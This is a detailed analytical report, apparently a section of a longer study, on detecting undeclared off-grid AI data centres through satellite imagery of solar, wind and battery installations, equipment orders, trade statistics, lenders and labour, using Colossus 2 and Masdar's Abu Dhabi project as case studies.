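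Colossus 2 is the second Memphis data centre of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports a count of 720 Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized lithium batteries, in a July 2026 satellite image of the site. Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026), a second-hand account, dates the image to 11 July and notes that neither company had confirmed the count or published the battery's specifications. A Megapack stores about 3.9 megawatt-hours, so 720 of them would hold about 2.8 gigawatt-hours.

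On 20 August a SpaceX developer told the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the regional power utility, that the battery would store 3.3 GWh. The company published the same figure in September, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Colossus 2 набирает мощность* (2026). The estimate from the image was 15 per cent too low. Either more containers arrived after July or each one holds about 4.6 MWh. Someone who counted the containers on 11 July would still have had a usable figure almost six weeks before the company gave one.

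Power is harder to estimate from a count, because Megapack models differ in how fast they discharge. Novaknown gives a range of 720 to 1,400 MW for the 720 containers, while the head of the Memphis utility spoke of 2,000 MW, which may include other equipment. Estimates for the older Memphis site also vary. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists about 120 MW for 119 Megapacks counted in images from May 2026, but its timeline lists 324 MW for 168 Megapacks in May 2025, nearly twice as much per container. It does not explain why the later count is lower by 49.

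The battery at Colossus 2 was already public knowledge, and a count from satellite images added its size. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), a dated log of satellite observations, records a battery facility connected to the building by 8 September 2025 and more batteries in place by the following January. In November 2025, Tesla North's *xAI Taps $375M in Tesla Megapacks to Power Colossus II* (2025) quoted xAI's posts welcoming new deliveries. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes this use of satellite images, as an independent check where public information is incomplete.

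The image could not show what charged the battery, because the containers would look the same from above whether their electricity came from gas turbines, the grid or solar panels. In August the developer told TVA's board that it had no grid connection yet, and the site was running on gas turbines. *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) reports that TVA had connected the data centre by December.

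The number of Megapacks is more informative. Epoch AI estimates that the computers at Colossus 2 drew 946 MW in June 2026, so 2.8 GWh of batteries would run them for about three hours. This fits the site's reported agreement with TVA, which requires it to be able to leave the grid for up to four hours when supply is short. A gigawatt data centre running on solar power needs 16 GWh of storage, or about 4,100 Megapacks, to get through a winter night. An analyst who finds a battery yard that large next to a gigawatt data centre has good reason to suspect that the site runs on solar power.

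Battery yards also go up quickly. In November 2026 a Tesla investor posted photographs of Megapacks worth more than $250 million at SpaceX's planned data centre in southern Texas. He said the ground had been empty less than 90 days earlier. *SpaceX установила аккумуляторы Tesla Megapack на $250 млн на площадке будущего дата-центра* (iXBT, 2026), which reported the story, notes that SpaceX had not confirmed the value or scale of the delivery. If the investor is right, a quarterly survey could show bare ground in one edition and a finished yard in the next.

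### How many solar parks are this large

TransitionZero's *Solar Asset Mapper* page lists about 105,000 sites covering 29,000 square kilometres, an average of 0.28 square kilometres each. That average is less than 1/300 of the area of the 5.2 GW Abu Dhabi project. The 1,331 GW in the Solar Asset Mapper would be enough for 256 parks of 5.2 GW, but the true number of parks that large must be much lower because most solar farms are small.

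A better estimate needs an assumption about how sizes are distributed. The sizes of cities and companies roughly follow a power law, in which small ones are very common and numbers fall off steadily as size increases. If solar farms do the same, the number larger than x megawatts is about

n(x) = N × (x^(−a) − m^(−a))

where N is the number of sites of at least 1 MW, m is the size of the largest in megawatts, and a sets how fast the numbers fall. The Mapper's 108,000 sites average 12.3 MW. If the largest park is 10 GW, that average requires an a of about 0.925, and the formula gives 18 parks above 5.2 GW. Setting the largest at 7 GW gives 11, and 20 GW gives 23.

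About 20 is therefore a reasonable but rough guess. Solar farm sizes may not follow a power law at the top end. An inventory may also list a giant park as several sites if different owners built its parts, so the number of continuous fields that look this large from above could be higher.

China has 43 per cent of the detected capacity, the United States 13 per cent and India 8 per cent. If the 20 were distributed in the same proportions, eight or nine would be in China. The actual number is probably higher, because China and India concentrate their panels in vast desert clusters, such as Talatan in Qinghai and Khavda in Gujarat, while American solar is spread over many separate projects.

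A new 5 GW solar field would attract far more attention in some countries than in others. It would add less than 1 per cent to China's solar total but more than double Egypt's, which the Mapper shows as 3 GW. In Iraq, which has 0.3 GW, it would be major energy news.

An analyst could examine every new solar park of 5 GW or more. TransitionZero's *A year of solar acceleration* (2026) counted 2,085 new solar sites of all sizes in the last quarter of 2025. The next edition added about 1,535 sites and 85 GW, including growth at existing sites. In the power-law estimate, parks of 5 GW or more hold about a tenth of all capacity. If they also account for a tenth of the added capacity, one or two new ones appear each quarter.

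### What would mark out an off-grid field

An ordinary solar park has a substation, which is a fenced yard of transformers that raise the voltage. A line of pylons usually runs from there to the grid, even at fairly small plants. TransitionZero mentions two Spanish plants, totalling 90 MW, for which the owner built 2.5 kilometres of 400-kilovolt line. An off-grid field could do without a high-voltage line and send its power over short, lower-voltage cables to a large building nearby.

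Tracing power lines can also show which data centre a power plant supplies. The turbines that power Colossus 2 stand across the state line in Mississippi, at a former Duke Energy power plant. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres, published images of the medium-voltage lines being built between the two sites.

A site with no visible power line may still be connected to the grid. The Abu Dhabi project's grid connection will run underground, so an analyst who looked only for pylons would mistake it for an off-grid plant. An analyst could also wrongly assume that a site with visible lines is drawing grid power, because an image doesn't show how much electricity is flowing through them. Cleanview notes that the Mississippi site kept its old high-voltage lines to a TVA gas plant, although in May 2026 Colossus 2 was taking no power from the grid.

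Solar panels next to a data centre are little evidence that it runs on solar power unless there are enough of them to supply it. In June 2026, Epoch AI noticed that panels had appeared beside Colossus 1, where Cleanview lists a 100 MW solar project. Even at the 25 per cent capacity factor of a Gulf desert, a project of that size would average 25 MW, while Epoch AI estimates that the computers there draw 340 MW.

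Solar fields seen in satellite images can also be checked against public records. Global Energy Monitor searches public sources for every solar project above 20 MW, so it would be odd for a field of several gigawatts to appear in images but in no company announcement, permit or grid plan. For smaller sites, a missing record means almost nothing. Kruitwagen and colleagues could match only 43 per cent of their detections to the two public databases they checked. A government could also publish an ordinary-looking record for a field with another purpose.

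A short calculation shows how far being seen is from being suspected. Suppose that 20 parks of this size exist and that there is one chance in ten that one of them secretly powers AI. Satellites find all 20, but this doesn't change the probability for any particular park, which is 1 in 200. Now suppose that some clue, such as the lack of an export line, appears at 90 per cent of off-grid AI sites and at 10 per cent of ordinary parks. If the probability before the clue was p, the probability after it is

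0.9p ÷ (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

If a park has no visible line, the probability rises from 0.5 to 4 per cent. About two of the 20 parks would show this clue even if all 20 were innocent. A second clue of the same strength, such as enough batteries for a whole night, raises the probability to 29 per cent. A third, such as a huge building with a cooling plant beside it, raises it to 79 per cent.

The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the clues are independent, but in practice they overlap. An off-grid aluminium smelter in the desert would also have no export line, a battery yard sized for the night and a very large building. For such a site, the first clue would make the other two much less informative, and the true probability would be well below 79 per cent.

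## Wind farms: size, gaps in supply and visibility

Unlike solar panels, wind turbines can generate at night, and farmers can keep working most of the ground between them. But the wind can drop across a whole country at once, and supplying a gigawatt takes hundreds of turbines, each far taller than almost anything else in the countryside.

### Turbines and land

The average American land turbine installed in 2024 had a rating of 3.5 MW and a rotor 137 metres across, with its hub 106 metres above the ground, as Wiser, Millstein and colleagues (2025) report in *Land-Based Wind Energy Technology Data Update*. In the same year the national fleet had a capacity factor of 34 per cent, and farms completed in 2023 reached 37.5 per cent. At the higher figure, averaging one gigawatt takes

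1 ÷ 0.375 = 2.67 GW

of turbines, or about 760 machines of average size. At the 2024 average of $1,850 per kilowatt they would cost about $4.9 billion, without any storage.

Fewer turbines would be needed if each were larger. *Land Based Wind* (2025), from the American national laboratory NLR (formerly NREL), describes near-future designs of up to 8.3 MW, and about 320 of these would be enough. Single projects of the necessary size already exist. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects the 3.5 GW SunZia project in New Mexico to dominate new wind connections in the western United States in 2026. At a capacity factor of 37.5 per cent, SunZia would average 1.3 GW.

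Each turbine slows the air behind it, so a wind farm needs wide gaps. *Technoeconomic Feasibility of Wind and Solar Generation for Off-Grid Hyperscale Data Centres* (2025), a study from Loughborough University, describes the traditional rule of seven rotor diameters between turbines along the prevailing wind and four across it. For the average American turbine this comes to

7 × 4 × (0.137 km)² = 0.53 km²

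each, or about 400 square kilometres for 760 of them. The study also cites work by Meyers and Meneveau, who put the most economical spacing at 15 diameters in both directions. That would stretch the farm to 3,200 square kilometres.

Real farms fall between these figures. *Land Resources for Wind Energy Development Requires Regionalized Characterizations* (Dai, Valanarasu and colleagues, 2024) cites two surveys of the land that wind farms enclose. Harrison-Atlas and colleagues found 4.3 watts of turbine capacity per square metre, with a wide spread, and Miller and Keith found about 2.

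Dai and colleagues measured only the ground disturbed by construction at 318 wind farms in the western United States. Their software labelled roads, turbine pads and clearings in aerial photographs with pixels of a metre or less. Farms on land with little earlier development had 63.8 watts of capacity per square metre disturbed. On heavily modified land, such as farmland, the figure was 447 watts, largely because the roads were already there.

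| How the land is measured | Capacity, W/m² | Land for 2.67 GW, km² |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosed, 7 × 4 diameter rule | 6.7 | 400 |
| Enclosed, Harrison-Atlas and colleagues | 4.3 | 620 |
| Enclosed, Miller and Keith | about 2 | about 1,330 |
| Disturbed, little-developed land | 63.8 | 42 |
| Disturbed, heavily modified land | 447 | 6 |

A solar field for the same load covers 90 to 150 square kilometres almost completely. A wind farm disturbs less than half as much ground but spreads the disturbance over an area at least four times as large. The wind figures do not include any reserve for calm weather.

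### When the wind drops

The power in wind rises with the cube of its speed, so halving the speed leaves an eighth of the power. Most turbines stop when the wind falls below about 3 metres per second. Spreading turbines across a country does not always prevent gaps in supply, because a calm can cover all of it. Finland had 9,405 MW of turbines in the first half of 2026, and figures presented by Manner (2026) show that their output averaged 24 per cent of that capacity. At the lowest point their combined output was slightly below zero, presumably because idle turbines draw power for their own equipment.

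A battery that had to carry a gigawatt through three windless days, with the same losses as in the solar calculation, would need

72 ÷ (0.95 × 0.95) = 80 GWh

or four times the storage of the Abu Dhabi project. Extra turbines are a poorer substitute for batteries than extra panels. If output falls to 5 per cent of rated capacity, it takes 20 GW of turbines to supply one gigawatt.

Adding solar helps if the sun shines while the air is still. In a Gulf desert, the 4.5 GWdc of panels calculated earlier would carry the load through a clear, windless spell, and the battery would need only the 16 GWh for the night. The wind turbines would cover windy, overcast days. Reinhardt suggests such a mix for this reason. If one day in ten were overcast and one in twenty calm, and these occurred independently, only one day in 200 would be both. But in northern Europe, winter high pressure often brings still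 air and low cloud together, and the short days provide little sunlight, so solar hardly reduces the storage needed for the worst week.

Yearly averages do not show this problem. *How to Power a 2.2 GW A.I. Data Center*, an infographic by the arts group Land Art Generator Initiative, pairs an Amazon campus in Indiana with 6.5 GW of solar, 5 GW of wind and 10 GWh of batteries. Average output would exceed the load by about 35 per cent, but the batteries would last only four and a half hours, which is shorter than a calm winter night. The infographic is therefore best read as an illustration of land use. Its figure of 28 square kilometres for pads, roads and substations is consistent with Dai and colleagues' measurements.

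#### A gigawatt in Finland

In *Techno-economic feasibility of a renewable baseload power supply for data centers* (2026), researchers at LUT University in Finland designed an off-grid supply that combines wind, solar, batteries and a backup plant. According to TaiyangNews' *LUT Study*, the backup plant runs on biogas. LUT University (2026) puts the required wind and solar capacity at about seven times the load. Even then, a data centre that cannot reduce its demand needs a backup plant large enough to carry its full load through long periods with little sun or wind.

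Seven gigawatts is well above the 4.2 GW of turbines needed to average one gigawatt at Finland's capacity factor of 24 per cent. Part of the seven gigawatts is solar, which produces mostly in summer, and the operator would have to discard much of the output in good weather. The university puts the cost at €103–121 per megawatt-hour, roughly half what Newkirk and colleagues calculated for off-grid solar in Colorado, though the two studies use different financial assumptions and the Finnish design can burn fuel.

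pv magazine's *Renewables-powered data centers feasible with sevenfold solar and wind overbuild, study finds* (2026) describes two versions of the design. One delivers full power for all 8,760 hours of the year. The other delivers the equivalent of at least 8,000 full hours, and at the best site this brings the cost below €80. The researchers assumed a constant load and did not model cooling.

The 8,000-hour version could fall short by up to 760 hours' worth of energy a year, or almost 32 days, mostly in winter. Both versions still need the backup plant.

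The Loughborough study reached a similar design for milder places. It sized off-grid supplies for a constant 50 MW load near Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, and wind was the largest source at all five. Each site also had gas engines able to carry the whole load. The modelled systems emit 21 to 74 kg of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, compared with 450 kg for electricity from the engines alone, so gas can supply at most 5 to 16 per cent of their energy. A real system could use a larger share of gas, because the study's wind output at three sites is higher than new European farms usually achieve.

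For a gigawatt, 5 to 16 per cent is equivalent to running engines at full power for 17 to 60 days a year. Most of that range exceeds the usual American limit for backup generators. Weather records show when a region was dark and calm, so an analyst would know which days to search for hot exhaust. The timing would be informative because ordinary standby diesels run for tests and power cuts, regardless of the wind.

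### Towers, shadows and radar

The blade tips of an average American turbine reach about 175 metres. With the sun at an angle e above the horizon, a structure of height h casts a shadow of length

L = h ÷ tan(e)

which for this turbine is about 300 metres at 30 degrees. The tower is only a few metres wide, less than one pixel in a free Sentinel-2 image, but the long shadow, the pale pad and the access road make a pattern that software can learn. Robinson and colleagues found about 375,000 onshore turbines in the worldwide survey that also mapped solar farms.

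Turbines are also a hazard to aircraft, so developers in the United States must notify the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before putting up anything taller than 61 metres. Wiser and colleagues use these notices to track the heights of unbuilt turbines. Once turbines are up, the public US Wind Turbine Database lists their positions and dimensions. Dai and colleagues started from that database, so they have shown that their software can map known wind farms, but not that it can find secret ones.

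A government could keep a secret wind farm out of both records, but it would still have to warn pilots or close the airspace, and either step could attract attention. Turbines normally carry flashing red lights at night, which people can see from many kilometres away. Some farms switch the lights on only when a radar detects an approaching aircraft, so a site with no lights showing could still be a wind farm.

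Spinning blades also disturb radar. A Doppler radar picks out moving objects by the shift in frequency of their echoes, and it can mistake blades for rain or aircraft. Over flat ground its range, in kilometres, is roughly

d = 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. A radar on a 20-metre mast could therefore detect the blade tips from about 70 kilometres. This would help a neighbouring country only near the border, but an aircraft carrying radar could look much further in.

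People near the site would easily notice the farm being built. An average blade is about 67 metres long, four times the length of a standard American trailer, and usually travels alone on a special truck. The 760 turbines would need about 2,280 blades, or roughly four blade deliveries a day for 18 months, and more trucks would bring the tower sections and machinery. The blade trucks need wide bends and strong bridges, so crews often have to alter the roads first.

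Ports handle many of these parts. Wiser and colleagues tracked $2.8 billion of US wind equipment imports in 2024. Almost $1.3 billion of this went to Massachusetts, Virginia and Rhode Island, which have ports that serve offshore wind farms but completed no wind capacity that year. The customs data therefore pointed to projects that did not yet appear in the installation figures. A country that makes its own turbines, as China does, would leave no such import record.

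### Turbines at sea

Wind is stronger and steadier offshore than on land. *Computing at Sea* (2026) assumes a capacity factor of 40 to 55 per cent for 15 MW turbines, so 120 to 170 of them would average a gigawatt. The paper argues that five such turbines could run a 30–35 MW data centre with only short-duration batteries. That seems optimistic, because the wind also drops at sea, and the paper's own preferred design adds another power source and a cable to the shore.

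Turbines at sea are easy for radar satellites to spot, because calm water reflects most of the microwaves away from the satellite and looks dark, while a steel tower sends back a bright echo. In *Global offshore wind turbine dataset*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2021) combined each year's images from Europe's Sentinel-1 radar satellites to filter out passing ships and keep fixed objects. They found 6,924 turbines in the waters of 14 countries by 2019, with an accuracy above 99 per cent on a separate set of test sites. Sentinel-1 covers coastal waters much better than the open ocean, so this method might miss a floating farm far from land.

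### One wind farm among many

The main argument against relying on these traces is that wind farms are so common that a new one would not seem unusual. The United States has more than 75,000 turbines on land, according to Windtech International, and supplying a gigawatt would add about 1 per cent to that number. NREL found that American wind farms together enclose an area the size of New Hampshire and Vermont combined, with crops and cattle on much of it.

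This argument is stronger in some countries than in others. Wiser and colleagues record that China added 79.8 GW of wind in 2024, so a 2.67 GW project would be about 3 per cent of that year's construction there. The same project would equal two-thirds of what the United States added and exceed Britain's total for the year. It would also enclose eight to seventeen times as much land as the median American wind farm, which encloses about 80 square kilometres.

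An operator could divide the turbines among a dozen farms of normal size, but each would need its own line to the data centre, and a private network of long cables is more unusual than one big wind farm. Dai and colleagues could recognise the strips cleared for buried cables until the vegetation grew back, so an analyst should look for such strips in archived images from the construction period.

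An off-grid wind farm might also waste an unusually large share of its output. The highest share of wind output discarded on any American regional grid in 2024 was 10.5 per cent. Even the Land Art Generator Initiative's light overbuild would waste about a quarter, and a more reliable design would waste more. On windy days, many turbines would have to stop, or all of them would have to produce less than they could. Repeated high-resolution images could reveal stopped rotors, which would suggest that the farm has nowhere to send its surplus, though a congested grid can have the same effect.

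## Buying panels, batteries and turbines

The owner of a solar field or wind farm orders equipment months or years before there is anything to photograph. The owner also has to ship and pay for it, and many of the companies that sell it publish their larger contracts. A gigawatt plant needs an enormous quantity of hardware, but the world market for some items is so large that the order would be hard to notice.

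### From gigawatts to shipping containers

The solar project in Abu Dhabi needs 5.2 GWdc of panels and 19 GWh of batteries to supply a constant gigawatt. That is about eight million panels, as estimated earlier. Energy & Utilities' *Hitachi ABB Power Grids wins contract for 2GW Al-Dhafra solar project* gives about 3.5 million for an earlier plant in the same emirate. Those panels average 570 watts, and at that rating the new project would need nine million.

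A 40-foot shipping container holds roughly 650 large panels, so eight million panels fill about 12,300 containers, about as many as one of the largest container ships can carry.

The batteries take up less space but are much harder to move. Sungrow's *PowerTitan 3.0 Liquid Cooled Energy Storage System Datasheet* (2025) lists 6.904 MWh of storage in a 20-foot container that weighs 55 tonnes. At that size the project needs

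19,000 ÷ 6.904 = 2,750 containers

with a combined weight of about 150,000 tonnes. An ordinary 20-foot container usually weighs 30 tonnes at most, so ports and hauliers have to treat these as heavy cargo. Energy-Storage.news' *Sungrow launches PowerTitan 3.0 with modular design* reports that batteries of this size are reaching the weight limit on some roads. They also count as dangerous goods, which a shipper has to declare.

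The number of containers depends on the battery model. The project's first choice held 6.25 MWh per unit and would have required 3,040 units. A news item published alongside *Sungrow Launches ESS Platform for Utility-Scale Applications* (Grover, 2025) gives 14.5 MWh for a unit from the Chinese company BYD, so 1,310 of those would be enough. An analyst who counts battery containers in a satellite image without knowing the maker could therefore misjudge the storage capacity by a factor of two. Supplier announcements often name both the maker and the model.

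The panels also need frames, inverters and transformers. Frames that follow the sun typically take 35 tonnes of steel per megawatt, and at that rate the project would need about 180,000 tonnes. It would also need about a thousand transformers in the field if each handles 5 MW. A wind farm would need the 760 average American turbines calculated earlier, plus their towers and 2,280 blades, among other equipment.

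### Which orders are large

*Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026), from the International Energy Agency's solar research programme (IEA PVPS), estimates that the world installed 698 GW of panels in 2025. The trade association SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW, according to its *New report* (2026). It forecasts 612 GW for 2026, according to PVTIME's *612GW! SolarPower Europe forecasts new global PV additions for 2026* (2026). On any of these figures, the Abu Dhabi panels are less than 1 per cent of a year's installations.

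Even a sudden order of this size would not strain the factories. IEA PVPS estimates that the market would have to reach about 1,000 GW a year for them to run at full capacity. Prices in China have fallen by more than 60 per cent since early 2023 and manufacturers have lost almost $5 billion since early 2024, so a large buyer would easily find willing sellers.

Batteries are a smaller market. Energy-Storage.news' *BloombergNEF forecasts 158GW of global energy storage deployments in 2026* (2026) gives 307 GWh of new storage in 2025 and a forecast of 459 GWh for 2026. The consultancy InfoLink counted only 8 GWh in the whole Middle East in 2025 and expects 20.1 GWh there in 2026, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Global energy storage installations surge 61.3% in 2025* (2026). The Abu Dhabi battery would equal 70 per cent of the record 27.1 GWh that the European Union installed in 2025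 (S&P Global, 2026).

Frames for the panels are a regional business too, since steel is bulky. GameChange Solar (2026), an American maker, announced an order to supply a 1.29 GW plant in Saudi Arabia and said its factories there can make 6 GW of frames a year. PV Tech's *Arctech signs 1.5GW solar PV tracker supply deal for Al Ajban project* notes that a competitor, TrinaTracker, has opened a 3 GW factory there. Frames for 5.2 GWdc would take more than half of the two companies' combined annual output in Saudi Arabia.

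| Item | Quantity | Market | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels | 5.2 GWdc | 698 GW installed worldwide, 2025 | 0.7% |
| Panels | 5.2 GWdc | 612 GW forecast worldwide, 2026 | 0.8% |
| Batteries | 19 GWh | 307 GWh installed worldwide, 2025 | 6% |
| Batteries | 19 GWh | 459 GWh forecast worldwide, 2026 | 4% |
| Batteries | 19 GWh | 8 GWh installed in the Middle East, 2025 | 240% |
| Panel frames | 5.2 GWdc | 9 GW a year, two makers' Saudi factories | 58% |
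| Wind turbines | 2.67 GW | more than 100 GW a year worldwide | under 3% |
| Batteries for three windless days | 80 GWh | 307 GWh installed worldwide, 2025 | 26% |

The last two rows describe the same wind-only plant. Its turbines would be a modest order, although outside China a handful of companies, led by Vestas, Siemens Gamesa, GE Vernova and Nordex, make most large turbines. Its batteries would equal about a quarter of all those installed worldwide last year, and no supplier could fill an order that large without being noticed.

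Heavy electrical equipment is scarce everywhere. Newkirk and colleagues report backlogs of several years for grid transformers, high-voltage circuit breakers and the special steel in transformer cores. An off-grid plant can avoid most of these delays because it doesn't need to raise its output to the voltage of a national grid. In their alternating-current design, power crosses the campus at 34.5 kilovolts, far below the 400 kilovolts of Abu Dhabi's main lines. Their cheaper direct-current design needs converters that raise the panels' output to ±10 kilovolts. Few companies could supply a gigawatt of these converters, so an order for them would be more informative than an order for eight million panels.

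### The Abu Dhabi contracts

Masdar named its preferred suppliers in January 2025, and the Chinese battery maker CATL was to provide all the storage. ESS News' *CATL to supply 19 GWh BESS for Masdar’s round-the-clock Abu Dhabi project* reports that CATL's shares rose by more than 5 per cent on the following Monday. The Indian contractor Larsen & Toubro (2025) announced that it would build the northern of two sites, each with 2.6 GW of panels and 9.5 GWh of batteries. Energy-Storage.news' *UAE* (2025) still listed CATL as the only battery supplier when construction began that October.

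Much of this turned out to be wrong. In March 2026 the Chinese state-owned contractor PowerChina announced that it, not Larsen & Toubro, would build the northern section, which had shrunk to 2.1 GW and 7.75 GWh. Yicai's *PowerChina Jumps by Limit After Inking EPC Contract* (2026) puts the contract at nearly 14 billion yuan ($2 billion) and reports that PowerChina's shares rose by 10 per cent, the Shanghai exchange's daily limit.

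Two months later, on 22 May, Sungrow (2026) became the first replacement for CATL, announcing that it would supply 7.5 GWh of batteries, in more than 1,000 units, and 2.6 GW of inverters. The datasheet lists 6.904 MWh per container, which implies 1,086 containers, consistent with the announcement. JinkoSolar announced a contract for 2 GW of panels, less than the 2.6 GW the trade press had expected. In July, BYD agreed to supply the remaining batteries. ESS News' *BYD to supply 11.275 GWh for Masdar’s Abu Dhabi RTC project* (2026) describes them as a single station with a power rating of 1,644 MW.

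An analyst could combine these company announcements to work out the plant's layout well over a year before it is due to run. If the northern section has 7.75 GWh of batteries, the southern one must have about 11.25 GWh, which is almost exactly the size of BYD's single station. Sungrow's batteries therefore probably go to the north. The north has only 2.1 GWdc of panels, however, so some of Sungrow's inverters may go south.

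The contracts also contain details that satellites cannot show. MEED's *Chinese firm announces $1.9bn Abu Dhabi renewables contract* (2026) reports that the plant should deliver steady power from April to October, when air conditioning drives up demand. This supports the earlier calculation that the plant would run short in winter without grid backup. MEED also gives 2028 as the completion date, while Masdar and most of its suppliers give 2027.

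None of the announcements names a data centre. Sungrow lists industry, businesses, homes and "emerging digital infrastructure" as possible users. The records are excellent for detecting purchases, but they give almost no help in linking them to particular data centres.

Orders for computers can appear in the same places. In August 2026, Larsen & Toubro (2026) told the Indian stock exchanges about an order to build a data centre for the cloud company Together AI. It calls the project India's largest data centre for Nvidia's B300 chips. If one contractor disclosed orders for a solar plant and a data centre in the same district, an analyst would have a strong reason to connect them.

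Masdar wanted publicity, but a secretive buyer would ask its suppliers to stay quiet. Stock-exchange rules make that harder for small suppliers, because a listed company has to disclose any contract large enough to affect its share price. BYD's batteries for Abu Dhabi might cost about a billion dollars, roughly 1 per cent of its yearly revenue, so BYD might not have to report such a sale by name. A small maker of frames or converters would find its order for the same project much harder to leave out of its accounts.

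### Customs, loans, land and labour

When equipment crosses a border, both the exporting and the importing country normally record it in their trade statistics. An importing government can falsify only its own figures. China publishes monthly export figures by type of product and destination, so a government hiding a purchase of Chinese panels would have to persuade China to alter its figures too.

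Panels are easy to track in these statistics because they have had their own international customs code since 2022. Storage batteries share a code with car and phone batteries, which makes a 19 GWh purchase harder to isolate in a country that also imports or builds electric cars. The recorded country of destination also may not be the final one, since Gulf ports re-export much of what they receive.

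Outside analysts worked out the size of Pakistan's solar boom largely from Chinese export data. IEA PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026) estimates that the country installed 15.8 GW in 2025, more than the official figure. Most of it went onto the roofs and land of people who wanted their own supply. The export data gave a national total but didn't show where the panels were. Some may still have been in warehouses, and IEA PVPS warns that imported, delivered, installed and working capacity are different quantities.

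The same caution applies to batteries. InfoLink counted 612 GWh of storage cells shipped worldwide in 2025 but only 275 GWh of storage installed. Part of the difference is stock and goods in transit, and part may be because the two totals cover different things. The difference is about 18 times the size of the 19 GWh Abu Dhabi battery, so comparing the totals could not reveal a missing battery of that size.

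A loan also leaves records with the lenders. Masdar borrowed $5.1 billion, and Gulf News' *US$6.1bn Abu Dhabi project combines 5.2GW solar capacity with 19GWh battery storage* names all 13 lenders, including HSBC, Bank of China, Société Générale and Germany's KfW IPEX-Bank. Banks that lend on a power plant normally want to see the site, the equipment contracts and the agreement to sell the electricity, so at least a dozen institutions in several countries would hold a file on the project. A government that paid from its own budget would leave no such files, though $6 billion would still be hard to hide in a small country's budget.

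Land records and building permits matter most where the land is private. An American developer would have to buy or lease 90 square kilometres for a solar field, perhaps from dozens of owners, and county offices would register the deeds. A wind farm would need agreements covering at least 400 square kilometres. In a state-owned desert, an internal decree may be enough.

A large construction project also needs many people, whoever owns the land. To mount eight million panels in 18 months, crews must install about 15,000 a day. If each worker installs 25 a day, that takes 600 people, plus others to drive posts into the ground, lay cables and unload about 27 container trucks a day. All these workers need housing and food, and in the Gulf most of them need visas. Recruiters advertise such jobs abroad, and workers post pictures of where they are. Secrecy rules could reduce these disclosures but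 would be hard to enforce on a workforce that changes every few months.

### A state that makes its own equipment

China installed about 60 per cent of the solar capacity added worldwide in 2025, and it makes most of the world's panels and storage batteries. If it built an undeclared solar plant for AI at home, the purchases would leave no trace in export statistics, ocean freight records or foreign lenders' files. The Chinese suppliers would still have shareholders to report to, but Chinese securities rules allow them to withhold anything that the state classes as secret.

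The domestic statistics are too coarse to fill the gap. Official reports give 349.8 GW of new Chinese solar in 2025, SolarPower Europe counted 382 GW, and IEA PVPS thinks the total may have reached 415 GW. Chinese reports often give the output of the inverters, and analysts have to guess how many panels feed each one, so the 65 GW range doesn't mean that solar farms are missing from the records. But the range is more than 12 times the size of the Abu Dhabi field, so these statistics wouldn't reveal an extra 5 GWdc.

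Batteries are hardly better. China installed more storage in December 2025 alone than the United States did all year, according to pv magazine's *Global BESS demand jumps 51% in 2025 as installations top 300 GWh* (2026). The US total was 57.6 GWh, according to *NEW REPORT* (2026) from SEIA, the country's solar trade association. At its December pace, China would install the equivalent of the Abu Dhabi battery in about ten days.

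The United States and India fall between China and a pure importer, since both make panels but buy many of their battery cells abroad, mostly from China. An American project with 19 GWh of storage would equal a third of the storage the country installed in 2025, and Chinese exporters would know about part of it. India added 1.8 GW of off-grid solar that year, so a 5.2 GWdc off-grid plant, if honestly reported, would have nearly quadrupled that figure.

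Purchase records are therefore strong evidence about countries that have to import this equipment, but weak evidence about China. An analyst looking for an undeclared site in China would have to rely on satellite images, informants and tracing AI chips, some of which China has had to buy from abroad.

### When ordinary orders stand out

Large solar and battery orders are now so common that most are not evidence of hidden computing. Before the Abu Dhabi contract, BYD sold 12.5 GWh of batteries to Saudi Electricity for the Saudi grid. In August 2026 Larsen & Toubro won three more Middle Eastern battery projects totalling 6 GWh, according to Angel One's *L&T Share Price in Focus* (2026). Batteries are also routine at data centres. *Recent AI data centre BESS technology and deployment partnerships* (Critchley, 2026) describes a standard design from Siemens and the battery company Fluence for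 a grid-connected 136 MW site.

The ratio of storage to solar is more useful than the size of either order. The world installed 307 GWh of storage and 698 GW of panels in 2025, or 0.44 GWh for each gigawatt of panels. Abu Dhabi has

19 ÷ 5.2 = 3.7 GWh per GWdc

which is more than eight times as much. Newkirk and colleagues' off-grid design for southern California, with its larger field, has 2.4. A ratio above 2 at a single site suggests that the owner wants power all night. It is less telling for a whole country, because a utility may buy batteries to support solar farms that it built years ago. The Saudi order alone comes to 1.8 GWh for each gigawatt of panels that Saudi Arabia added in 2025.

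Another clue is how long a battery can run at full power. The average for storage added in 2025 was 2.7 hours, and the three Larsen & Toubro projects are four-hour batteries, while BYD's station in Abu Dhabi can run for 6.9 hours. Sungrow says its own units charge for 8 hours and discharge for 16, which explains the difference. The battery needs enough power to charge during the sunny hours, about 1.4 GW to fill 11.275 GWh in eight hours, and enough energy to last through the night. This clue can easily be absent, since a four-hour battery also works if the operator discharges it slowly.

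An ordinary solar park also needs a customer and a way to deliver electricity to it. There are records of the Al Dhafra plant's large step-up transformers and its 400-kilovolt cables, and Wirenet's *Ducab to supply cable for a solar plant* mentions the cables. A buyer who ordered panels and a night's worth of batteries but no high-voltage equipment, and had no agreement to sell the electricity, would look odd. A missing announcement is weak evidence on its own, because companies don't publicise every transformer.

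The combination to look for is at least 5 GWdc of panels and more than 2 GWh of storage per GWdc, arriving at one place within a year or two, with no sign of a grid connection or a customer. A smelter or a mine could still explain these deliveries. If the same place also receives industrial chillers and large numbers of servers, AI computing becomes the most likely explanation, and an inspectorate would have good grounds to ask to visit.

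The solar and battery part of this test will get weaker as more utilities buy enough storage for a whole night. Energy-Storage.news noted in 2025 that developers were already building other plants for round-the-clock supply, though rarely as large as Abu Dhabi's, and Masdar hopes to repeat its design elsewhere. Analysts will then be less able to tell from a high ratio who is using the power, and will have to give more weight to the missing grid connection and the orders for cooling equipment and chips.

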